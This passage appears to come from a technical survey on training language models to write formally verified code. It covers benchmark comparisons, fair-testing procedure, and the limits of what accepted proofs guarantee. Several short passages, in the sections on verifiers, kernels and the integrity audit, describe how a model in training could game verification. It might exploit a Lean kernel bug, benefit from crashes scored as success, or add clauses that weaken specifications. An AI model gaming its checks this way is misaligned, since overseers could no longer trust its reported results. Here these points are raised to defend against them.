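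Longer attempts helped version 1.5 as well. Mistral AI tested it on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. It solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million and 587 with four million. Mistral estimates the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with at least $300 for Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 580.

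These are mathematical problems, and Mistral says it trained the model mainly for mathematics. Its evidence about programs consists of case studies, including a search for bugs in Rust code. In another, Leanstral 1.5 proved that insertion and deletion in an AVL tree, a self-balancing search tree, take time proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. The model used 2.7 million tokens on the proof and had to condense its working notes 22 times to stay within its context limit.

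## Testing a trained model and comparing it with larger ones

Mistral AI's comparison of Leanstral with Claude is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts Claude's scores are based on. Many other published comparisons have similar gaps. Whether a small model seems to match a large one can depend on which tasks the test contains and how the researchers chose the model version they reported.

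### A procedure for a fair test

Someone who has trained a model can test it in seven steps:

1. Group programs that solve the same problem, and assign each whole group to training, validation or test.
2. Run every test task's reference solution through the verifier, and drop the tasks whose reference fails.
3. Freeze the specifications, and run both the verifier and the integrity audit on every answer. The verified rate counts only answers that pass both.
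4. Give every model the same budget of attempts, turns and tokens, and publish it along with the cost.
5. Choose the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) on the validation set, then run the test set once.
6. Test that checkpoint in a language or project that was absent from training.
7. Publish the number of test tasks and a list of the ones each model solved.

The grouping in step 1 is easy to get wrong. Ma and colleagues tried to keep near-duplicates in DafnyBench on the same side of their split by giving each program a group label computed from its file path and the form of its specification. But every file has its own path, so each of the 782 programs got its own group, and two people's versions of binary search could end up on opposite sides.

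Their split of SWE-Proof is stricter. Five of its 12 projects appear only in training, six appear only in the test, and the largest supplies tasks to both. Of the 109 test tasks for code generation, 62 come from projects that the model never trained on. Scoring these 62 separately from the other 47 would show how much familiarity with a project helps.

Step 2 matters because a benchmark's own reference programs can fail. In a Nagini version of HumanEval, 14 of the 106 reference programs failed under the verifier that Ma and colleagues used. They dropped these tasks because a model's failure on one of them could be due to a problem with the task.

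The budget in step 4 needs detail because an "attempt" can mean very different amounts of work. One attempt is a session of up to 20 turns for Ma and colleagues, a chain of up to ten repairs for Sun and colleagues, and a search that can take more than 200 rounds for Goedel-Code-Prover.

The task lists in step 7 help to judge small differences between two models, because they show which tasks one model solves and the other doesn't. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either one. The probability that all of them favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, if there are five such tasks, and about 3% if there are six. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of fewer than six tasks is therefore never enough to show that one model is better, however large the test.

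### A 35-billion-parameter model against Claude

Ma and colleagues compared their largest trained model with two commercial models. The numbers of programs below follow from the percentages.

| DafnyBench task | Test programs | Trained model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 124 | 93.5% (116) | 92.7% (115) | 97.6% (121) |
| Annotation repair | 129 | 76.7% (99) | 90.7% (117) | 95.4% (123) |

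On code generation, the trained model solved one more program than Sonnet and five fewer than Opus. These differences are too small to rank the three models. On annotation repair, Sonnet solved 18 more programs than the trained model. A lead that large would arise by chance at most about 1% of the time, no matter how many programs were solved by only one of the two models.

Ma and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they scored the trained model on the test programs every five training steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest score. Their main runs at this size lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each run gave them 22 to 37 scores to choose from.

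Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much the choice of checkpoint can affect the reported gain. The model had to fix 109 real issues in Python projects and write a verified Nagini program for each fix. In the run without the proof specialist, the share of issues fixed at eight successive checkpoints was 62.4%, 60.6%, 68.8%, 67.9%, 68.8%, 68.8%, 63.3% and 63.3%. The gain over the first checkpoint is 6.4 points if measured at the best checkpoint and 0.9 if measured at the last. They found no significant trend in these scores.

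The 93.5% also includes help from the specialist. Without that help, the best checkpoint solved 88.7%, or 110 programs, five fewer than Sonnet. The trained model had another advantage, since it had practiced on 626 other DafnyBench programs. But DafnyBench has been public since 2024, so the Claude models may have seen some of the test programs with their solutions.

On SWE-Proof code generation, Ma and colleagues report 100% for the trained model, 95.4% for Sonnet and 97.3% for Opus. The models may have taken different tests, so the 100% is weak evidence that the small model is ahead. The small model scored 56.3% before training and 87.5% without the specialist, but neither score is possible on a test of 109 tasks. Its repair scores, 3.1% before training and 68.8% after, aren't possible on the stated 58 tasks either. All four scores are possible on a test of 32 tasks, whereas Sonnet's 95.4%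 is possible with 109 tasks but not with 32.

### Transfer to other languages

Ma and colleagues also tested their model on versions of HumanEval in Dafny, Nagini and Verus, none of which they had used in training. They used the checkpoints trained on DafnyBench for Dafny and Verus, and the ones trained on SWE-Proof for Nagini. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

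| Language and task | Tasks | Before training | After training | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, annotation repair | 110 | 54.5% | 70.0% | 1.8% |
| Dafny, code generation | 131 | 67.9% | 92.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Nagini, annotation repair | 77 | 23.1% | 36.4% | 7.0% |
| Nagini, code generation | 90 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 6.3% |
| Verus, annotation repair | 84 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 46% |
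| Verus, code generation | 93 | 17.2% | 36.6% | 0.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from learning to use the test environment. Before training, the model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of its attempts, depending on the test, and afterwards it always submitted something. In Nagini code generation, these attempts made up 11.0% of the total, which could account for most of the 13.7-point gain. In Dafny code generation, they made up only 8.4%, so at least 16 of the 24.5 points gained must have another cause.

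The Verus result is the best evidence of transfer, because the reinforcement learning used neither the language nor the verifier. But the transfer was limited. In code generation, 70.4% of the trained model's turns contained no action the environment could carry out, up from 51.0% before training, and 91% of its attempts ran to the turn limit. Ma and colleagues suspect that the model struggled with Rust and Verus syntax. If so, a little fine-tuning on Verus programs might help more than further training in Dafny.

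HumanEval has been public since 2021, and most language models have probably seen its problems in Python. These tests therefore measure transfer to another language or to a different kind of task, but not to unfamiliar problems.

### TopoVerus against Claude Sonnet 4.5

TopoVerus, the 32-billion-parameter model that writes a counterexample before each repair, solved 61.6% of 471 Verus problems, compared with 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three tries per problem, TopoVerus solved 72.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 65.9%.

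| Test set | Problems | TopoVerus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObfsBench | 266 | 69.9% | 62.0% |
| VeriCogen | 89 | 49.4% | 26.7% |
| VeruSAGE | 53 | 30.2% | 75.5% |
| VerusBench | 26 | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| DafnyBench, translated | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| HumanEval | 15 | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| LeetCode | 5 | 20.0% | 40.0% |

TopoVerus's overall lead over Sonnet depends on the mix of problems. On the 53 VeruSAGE tasks, which come from real systems, Sonnet solved 40 and TopoVerus solved 16. On all the other tasks combined, TopoVerus solved about 50 more than Sonnet. If each test set counts equally, TopoVerus's lead falls from 5.7 points to 2.4 (54.0% against 51.6%), and Sonnet would have led on a test with more systems code.

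Even the lead on small programs calls for some caution. More than half of the problems come from ObfsBench, which may overlap with TopoVerus's training programs. Sonnet's score on VeriCogen is also suspiciously low, since GPT-4o reached 40.4% there despite being an older model that did far worse on ObfsBench. Something in the setup may have lowered Sonnet's score, such as the Lynette checker rejecting its repairs.

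Sun and colleagues also describe a 63-problem validation set drawn from VerusBench, DafnyBench, HumanEval and LeetCode. The reported test also has 63 problems from these four sets, so it seems to include the validation set. The examples for fine-tuning TopoVerus came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the model TopoVerus beat.

### How quickly the benchmarks filled up

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models when most of them solve nearly all of it. DafnyBench came close to that point within about two years. The best model solved about 68% of its annotation repair tasks in 2024 and about 89% in 2025. Tan, who ran the 2025 test, kept the original prompts and scoring rules, so better models probably explain the rise. Together, the models in that test solved about 96% of the tasks.

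Dafny accepts about 27% of these programs without any annotations, so progress on the rest was faster than progress overall. If the best models passed every program that needs no annotations, their success rate on the others rose from about 56% to 85%.

Scores on VERINA, the collection of 189 Lean tasks, approached the maximum even faster. According to *Verina* (2025), its problems come from sources such as MBPP, LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, and people checked and revised every task. The benchmark can test code, specifications and proofs separately or in combination, so two VERINA scores may measure different skills.

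*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 Lean proof obligations from real verification projects, along with the definitions and files that each one depends on. In one, the model must prove that renaming a type's variables twice gives the same result as renaming them once with both changes combined. The proof involves 16 definitions from the project and two lemmas from the same file. Three months after the benchmark appeared, a company claimed to have solved nearly all of it.

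| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 2024 | Best model tested | About 68% | Annotation repair |
| DafnyBench | 2025 | Best model tested | About 89% | Annotation repair, same rules |
| DafnyBench | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | Annotation repair, 129 tasks, up to 20 turns |
| VERINA | 2025 | o3 | 4.9% | Proofs |
| VERINA | September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.3% | Code and proofs, up to five attempts |
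| VERINA | 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 68.8% | Proofs about given code, 32 runs |
| VERINA | May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 62.6% | 187 tasks, first answer plus up to five repairs |
| VERINA | May 2026 | Aleph | 100% | Company claim, task not stated |
| VeriSoftBench | By May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | As Aleph's developer reports it |
| VeriSoftBench | By May 2026 | Aristotle | 69% | As Aleph's developer reports it |
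| VeriSoftBench | May 2026 | Aleph | 94% | Company claim |

Aleph is an agent from the company Logical Intelligence (2026), which announced these results in a press release. In the release, the company doesn't state how many attempts Aleph made, what they cost, or whether Aleph wrote the VERINA code and specifications or only the proofs. The last point matters because Li and colleagues found theorems in their VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri tasks that random testing showed to be false. If some of those were in VERINA, a score of 100% would be possible only on a corrected version of VERINA or a different task.

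Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* also says that VERINA has no public leaderboard and that the benchmark's developers confirmed the result. The claim would be much stronger if they published the score on VERINA's own page, with the version and the budget. Until then, it's reasonable to treat the 100% as a sign that VERINA is nearly saturated, but not as a score to compare other models against.

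Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes a public ranking for two Verus test sets, VerusBench and VeruSAGE-Bench. The ranking is meant to make comparisons transparent.

### Tests from real projects

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) describes how to make tests from systems that people have already verified. The pipeline makes a separate task from every function or lemma with a proof in eight open-source Rust projects, including operating systems and storage systems. The 849 tasks average about 50 lines of proof each, compared with about 10 in VerusBench.

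Most of the about 950 lines in a task are context, so the model has to find the few definitions and lemmas that matter. A harder subset includes the tasks that no model or agent in the original study could prove. Since these tasks were chosen because those models failed them, the subset is better for tracking newer models than for comparing them with older ones.

Tan's Dalek-Bench does something similar in Lean. It is based on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. People had already proved parts of the library's Lean translation correct. Tan removed the proofs and made 190 tasks, each built around the main correctness theorem for one Rust function.

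Most tasks also include helper goals, which are supporting theorems from the original proof. They show how to break up the problem, but the model has to prove them too. The grader rejects any solution that relies on the original proofs or on forbidden axioms. The benchmark has 4,933 helper goals. The median task has 10, the most in any task is 179, and 41 tasks have none.

On Tan's sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 5 with tools and 3 without, but the run with tools cost $207.53 instead of $8.75. A different sample could easily change such a score, because the number of helper goals varies widely between tasks. The 20 tasks on Montgomery curve arithmetic have a median of 74 helper goals, while the 19 on constants have five in total.

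Real projects can also supply specifications before anyone has written a proof. Galois' *FVSpec* starts with 11,039 property-based tests from Python repositories. Each test checks a general property, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, on many generated inputs. Language models translate these properties into Lean theorems with the proofs left blank. This gives a much larger and more varied benchmark, but without reference proofs, a model's failure to prove a theorem may mean that the translated theorem is false.

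### Where small models keep up

Trained models of about 32 to 35 billion parameters can match large commercial ones on short programs in a language they were trained on. The best evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, whose model and its specialist solved about as many Dafny code generation tasks as Sonnet 4.6. TopoVerus supports the same conclusion for repairs in Verus. Both comparisons used Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced.

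Proving that somebody else's code is correct is harder. Ma and colleagues' model repaired 76.7% of the DafnyBench programs, less than the 89% that the best commercial model reached in 2025, although the two tests used different rules. Ma and colleagues conclude that their model still lacks skill in proof rather than in programming.

The gap is widest on systems code, but training data may matter there as much as model size. TopoVerus was trained on small programs and fell far behind Sonnet 4.5 on systems code. VeruSyn's model, whose training data also included an agent's work on real systems, came within five points of Sonnet 4.5 on a larger set of systems tasks, but only with many attempts and repairs.

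Models much smaller than this are further behind. After training, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters solved only about half of the tasks in each part of DafnyBench, where both Claude models solved over 90%. Goedel-Code-Prover shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can still prove many theorems in Lean, but only with long and repeated searches.

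## What an accepted proof guarantees and what it leaves out

All these scores count accepted proofs. An accepted proof guarantees that every execution of the program that starts with the preconditions true meets the specification, provided the trusted base is sound and the environment behaves as the proof assumes.

An accepted proof's guarantee depends on conditions, each of which can fail. For example, Dafny checks preconditions at every call from other verified code, but the compiled method doesn't test them when it runs, so a handwritten Python script can call it with values that the proof doesn't cover.

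### Partial and total correctness

A proof of partial correctness shows that if the program finishes, its result satisfies the postconditions. A proof of total correctness also shows that the program finishes.

Hoare's rules give partial correctness. Dafny proves total correctness unless the program contains the clause "decreases *", which allows a loop or a method to run forever. Servers need to run forever, but an integrity audit should reject the clause if the model added it. For the Lean functions that Aeneas produces from Rust, a theorem that the outcome is "ok" proves total correctness, because it rules out both "fail" and "div".

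Even a proof of total correctness doesn't limit how long a program takes to finish. A loop whose termination measure starts at 2⁶⁴ and falls by 1 on each pass will finish, but at a billion passes per second that takes almost 600 years.

### What specifications usually omit

Find's postconditions describe only the position it returns, so a version that searched the whole array a thousand times before answering would also satisfy them. Specifications can include running time, as in Leanstral's proof about AVL trees, but most don't.

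Proofs also often leave out memory limits. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a crash in Verdi, a verified system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function on the lead server called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The function came directly from verified code, but the proof didn't cover the stack's memory limit.

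A program can also reveal secrets through its running time, which is one kind of side channel. Find returns sooner when x is near the start of the array, so anyone who can time the call learns roughly where x is without seeing the result. Cryptographic code often has to take the same time whatever the secret is, and a proof that its output is correct doesn't show that the code meets this requirement.

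Dafny's proof of Find also assumes that no other code runs at the same time. If another thread writes x into position 0 after the loop has passed it, Find may return a later position, which makes Q3 false. Nagini's permissions can rule out such interference, but the specification has to include them.

### What has to be trusted

Apart from the specification, the trusted base depends on the tool.

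| Layer | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof | Dafny, Boogie (an intermediate verifier) and Z3 | Verus and Z3 | The kernel |
| Producing the running code | Dafny's compiler and the target language's tools | Rust's compiler | Lean's compiler and a C compiler |
| Supporting the running program | The target language's runtime and libraries | Rust libraries without proofs | Lean's runtime and libraries without proofs |
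| Underneath | Operating system and hardware | Operating system and hardware | Operating system and hardware |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which use the proof assistant Coq. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 involved the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the clients, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

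A study of three verified distributed systems, all research prototypes, looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although such bugs are common in unverified distributed systems. Most of the bugs it did find were where verified code meets unverified code, in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines. The sample is small, and the study didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the core verifier or the hardware. Still, the results suggest testing a verified system first where it meets unverified code.

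### Verifiers and kernels

Two of the three tool bugs could make IronFleet's verification framework accept incorrect programs. One occurred when the installed libraries were incompatible, and the other when the operating system sent the framework a signal. Neither was an error in the logic of Dafny or Z3.

The same kind of failure could easily occur in reinforcement learning, where a script runs the verifier thousands of times on busy machines. If the script treats a crash as a success, it rewards the model for programs that were never verified. The script should count a program as verified only when the verifier explicitly reports success. It also helps to occasionally check a program known to be incorrect and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

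Lean's small kernel has had serious bugs too. The release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean FRO, 2026) describe one, fixed on July 28, that allowed a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. Inductive types define data by listing the ways to build it, and the kernel skipped part of its type checking for certain nested ones. A malicious program running inside Lean could use this to get a false theorem accepted, even by Comparator, the strictest of the Lean checkers described earlier.

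Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a kernel bug, but a model in training might find it. Anyone who uses Lean to check proofs during training should install kernel fixes promptly and recheck the proofs that earlier versions accepted.

### Compilers and runtimes

A proof about source code applies to the machine code only if the compiler translates the source correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

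One of them was CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Version 1.6 miscompiled this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in parentheses is either 0 or 1, both greater than −1, so the function should always return 1. When compiled with CompCert's PowerPC version, it returned 0, which would be the right answer if −1 were read as an unsigned number, because −1 would then become the largest value that fits. This bug and five similar ones were in the compiler's front end, which reads the source code and wasn't covered by the proof at the time.

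Two other bugs arose because the proof holds only for the PowerPC processor as CompCert formally describes it, and that description was incomplete. It left out the size limit on a number inside one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which handles CompCert's output next, rejected it.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimizes programs, but found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only one of these compilers in which their testing tool, Csmith, could find no wrong-code bugs. CompCert's correctness proof had prevented bugs in the parts it covered. Dafny's compiler and Rust's have no comparable proof, so a team that relies on them should also test the compiled program.

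The code that supports a running program can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can supply any file.

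The blogger removed the theorems and documentation and had a Claude agent look for bugs by fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the Lean code, but a 156-byte ZIP file caused a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. The size recorded in the file was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and adding 24 made the 64-bit number wrap around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read the data into them.

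The bug was in every version of Lean until then, so it could affect other Lean programs that read a length from an untrusted file. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists the fix, dated April 14, which makes the runtime report that it is out of memory. The agent also found that lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs, uses the file size given in a ZIP header without checking it, so a false size can crash the program.

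### Libraries, networks and hardware

Chapar, one of the systems Fonseca and colleagues examined, used a standard OCaml function to send messages between servers. If a message was too large for one network packet, sending failed, but the function kept the beginning of the message in a buffer and could join it to a later message. The receiving server sometimes accepted the combination as valid and stored data that no client had sent. The function's documentation didn't mention this behavior.

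Chapar also shows that a verified program can fail when its environment doesn't behave as assumed. Its algorithms require a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. When an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. The proof was still valid, but it applied only to reliable networks.

Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to find such bugs by testing the connecting code with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and false system errors. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Someone who adds a verified component to an ordinary application could test the code around it in the same way.

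Hardware is the last layer that a proof's guarantee depends on. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. For example, it computed 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The cause was a table in the chip with a few missing entries. No proof about a program would have prevented these errors, since such proofs assume that the processor divides correctly.

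### Several kernels for one proof

With a proof assistant, several programs can check the same proof. If a bug in one checker causes it to accept a false proof, a checker that other people wrote in another language will probably reject it. If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand false proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million.

In practice, the errors may be related. Yang and colleagues mention an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program had many errors in common, though Yang's team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer in its own tests. The risk is greater when someone is trying to cheat. The independent checker nanoda didn't have the kernel bug that Lean fixed in July 2026, but it had an unrelated bug, which has since been fixed. Lean FRO reports that Ramana Kumar wrote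 a single proof that exploited both bugs.

Independent checking matters most when nobody can read the proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude's help and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that, according to Alpöge, a printed version would be far too long for any person to check.

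The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day later. They first had to check that it proved the right statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, and the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. A person can read that definition without reading the proof's 17 million lines.

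Several checkers then examined the proof, including Lean's own kernel, con-leche and con-ron, according to the communities' statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The last two come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs address the weakness that Kumar exploited, but users still have to trust the compiler and the machine used to run the checkers. The communities ran the checks on an exported file that contains the proof but no code that could interfere with the checker.

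ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported file. By November 22, another checker, lean4lean, had accepted all 175,187 modules, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The official kernel had already accepted every module separately, but its check of the complete export was still running.

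ENTER.CO reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. That is a problem for mathematicians, who want to know why the hypothesis is true. It matters less for a program, because its users mainly need to know that it meets its specification. Anyone who has to change the program later may still want a proof they can follow.

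Lean FRO plans to make such checking routine with a single command that runs a project's proofs through every kernel shipped with Lean. Dafny doesn't offer this because it accepts the solver's answer and doesn't export a complete proof for another program to check. Extra kernels don't check the lower layers, so they would not have found the overflow in Lean's runtime. They also can't check whether a theorem describes the program that people use.

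### When the verified program isn't the one that ships

Verus verifies the Rust source itself, and Aeneas translates it automatically. SWE-Proof leaves a wider gap between the verified program and the code that ships, because a model writes the verified program separately.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 issues. One comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library that cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the smallest box that contains every point, so each side of the box must touch at least one.

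The fix calls existing Matplotlib functions, and verifying all of them and everything they call would be impractical. The benchmark therefore describes each unchanged function with an axiom, a statement that the proof may assume. For example, the proof may assume that a certain function returns exactly the original points when simplification is turned off. To test an axiom, the pipeline runs the real function on many inputs and rejects the axiom if any result contradicts it.

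Every task must pass further checks. The corrected program must verify, and a version with the original bug must fail verification. Small changes to the corrected program, such as replacing one operator, should usually make verification fail too. The pipeline then runs the corrected program and the real patched function on at least 100,000 inputs and looks for differences. A language model also compares the program with the patch step by step.

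These checks support a claim that Ma and colleagues call "verify implies resolve". If a program satisfies the specification and a patch to the project is equivalent to that program, then the patch passes the project's hidden tests. The verifier doesn't check this equivalence, and it can't check whether the specification captures what the issue asks for or whether the axioms are true of the real functions. Ma and colleagues say that the claim isn't a proof.

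The patch experiment in the reinforcement learning study by Ma and colleagues shows how far the two results can differ. Their 35-billion-parameter model wrote a Nagini program and a patch for each of 109 held-out issues. Only the project's withheld tests checked the patches. The table gives the results before training and the best results during training.

| Run | Program fully verified | Patch passed the tests |
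|---|---|---|
| With proof specialist | 76.1% → 88.1% | 59.6% → 72.5% |
| Without proof specialist | 84.4% → 89.9% | 62.4% → 68.8% |

With the specialist, the model produced verified programs for 96 issues (88.1%) and working patches for 79 (72.5%). Each number is the best result on its own measure, so they may come from different versions of the model. If they come from the same version, at least 17 issues had a verified program but a failed patch. The run without the specialist produced two more verified programs but four fewer working patches. Differences that small could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that more proofs mean better patches.

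A proof can succeed while the patch fails. In the Matplotlib issue, the model could write a verified program that turns simplification off but leave that change out of the patch. The proof would still be valid, but Matplotlib would still cut off the plot. A patch can also fail by breaking another part of the project that the specification doesn't cover.

A working patch doesn't imply a verified program either. The verifier may reject a correct program because it lacks an invariant, or the patch may be wrong in a way that the tests miss. Ma and colleagues measured the second problem for Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of 500 issues. They then had a language model search for new tests that the reference patch passed and Claude's patch failed. Claude's patches survived this search on only 58.2% of the issues. Some of the others may differ from the reference only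 in ways that the issue left open, but many are probably wrong.

A strong model can keep the program and the patch consistent. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 received the correct specification and had to submit a verified program with a matching patch. A panel of language models judged that the two made the same change in 99.3% of the cases it examined. A smaller model may do worse, so it would help to compare its programs and patches directly. This is fairly easy with Nagini because its programs are ordinary Python with annotations. Users can remove the annotations, run the program and the patched function on the same inputs, and look at every difference. With Lean, a model first has to translate the program into Python, and Ma and colleagues consider that step the weakest part of their guarantee.

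## Writing and checking the specification

Even when the verified program is the one that ships, the proof is only as useful as its specification. A verifier compares just the program and the specification, so it can't check whether the specification expresses what the author wanted.

Suppose someone wants a Dafny method that sorts a list of integers and writes:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
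  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]   // S1
```

S1 requires the output to be in order. The body "r := [];" satisfies it for every input, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Dafny accepts this program even though it throws all the data away.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since a list of zeros would pass. Requiring the same set of values as well still isn't enough. For [2, 1, 2], the list [1, 1, 2] is in order, has three elements and contains the same values, but a 2 has turned into a 1. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input:

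```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)                         // S2
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. Together, S1 and S2 allow exactly one output for each list of integers, but they can still be wrong. If the author wanted the largest number first, Dafny would accept a program that puts the smallest first. If the list held customer records sorted by age, S1 and S2 would allow customers of the same age to appear in any order, which may or may not matter.

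A specification can also be too strong, so that it rejects correct programs. If S1 used < instead of <=, no output would satisfy it for the input [2, 2], and no program could pass. Checking therefore means looking for this error as well as for specifications that are too weak and accept wrong programs.

### Known inputs and outputs

The easiest way to check a specification is to test whether it holds for an input and a known correct output. This doesn't require a program. For example, S1 and S2 both hold for the input [3, 1, 2] and the output [1, 2, 3].

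Correct input-output pairs can only reveal that a specification is too strong. S1 alone also accepts this pair. As with the palindrome specification in ATLAS, only a wrong output that S1 accepts, such as the empty list for [3, 1, 2], can show that S1 is too weak.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests preconditions in the same way, which gives four kinds of test. Its example is a method that takes a sorted array and returns the first position of a number k, or −1 if k is absent.

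| Test | Correct verdict | Faulty specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | Accept the input | Requires every element to be larger than the one before |
| Array [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | Reject the input, since it isn't sorted | Checks only the array's length |
| Array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, output −1 | Accept the output | Allows only positions inside the array |
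| Array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, output 3 | Reject the output, since the first 20 is at position 1 | Requires only that the element at the returned position is 20 |

A specification is a logical statement rather than ordinary code, so running it takes some work. Agarwal and colleagues first use Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test. If Verus can't prove either, they compile the specification into a Rust function and run it.

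This check can miss errors that the tests don't cover. For example, the version of Sort that requires the same length and the same set of values would pass every test without repeated numbers. Invalid cases are harder to collect than valid ones, but they catch faulty specifications that valid cases miss. When Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications written by GPT-5.3 Codex, 76.6% passed with only valid inputs and correct outputs, but only 57.8% passed when they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

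### Wrong programs and impossible inputs

Another way to find a weak specification is to write wrong programs on purpose and see whether they verify. For Sort, these could return an empty list, return the input unchanged, or drop repeated values. If Dafny accepts any of them, the specification is too weak.

A rejection is harder to interpret, because Dafny may reject a wrong program only for lacking a loop invariant, even though the specification would allow its output. It is safer to run the wrong program and check whether the specification allows the result. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collects wrong outputs by running three language models' attempts at each programming problem and keeping the outputs that differ from the correct answer, about 68 per problem. These outputs are more useful than random changes to a correct answer because they come from mistakes that models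 actually make.

Testing a specification only on wrong programs can't show that it is too strong. If S1 used <, S1 and S2 together would reject all three wrong programs above, but also every correct program.

The next check is whether any input can satisfy the preconditions. Suppose someone specifying Sort wants to allow lists of 1 to 1,000 elements but swaps the limits and writes "requires 1000 <= |s| <= 1". No list has such a length, so the specification covers no inputs and Dafny accepts any body.

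Calling the method once on a real input exposes the mistake, because Dafny has to prove the precondition at every call. But a single input can miss other preconditions that are too strict. If a model adds the precondition "a.Length == 0" to Find, for example, a call with an empty array still satisfies it. The test inputs should resemble what real callers will supply, including the largest and strangest cases. *Verus-SpecGym* has an average of 80 valid inputs per problem.

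A postcondition can also be impossible to satisfy, but a proof of total correctness rules this out for every allowed input, because it shows that the program produces an output that satisfies the postcondition.

### A second specification

Two people, or two models, can independently write specifications from the same description. A verifier then tries to prove that the two preconditions are equivalent and that the two postconditions are equivalent. If one specification includes S2 and the other omits it, the proof fails, and someone investigates the difference. Re:Form uses a one-sided version of this comparison as a reward.

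The comparison misses any mistake that both writers make. If the description just asks for a sorted list, both will probably assume ascending order. Two answers from the same model are even more likely to share a mistake. The proof can also fail for equivalent specifications if the verifier needs a lemma that nobody supplied.

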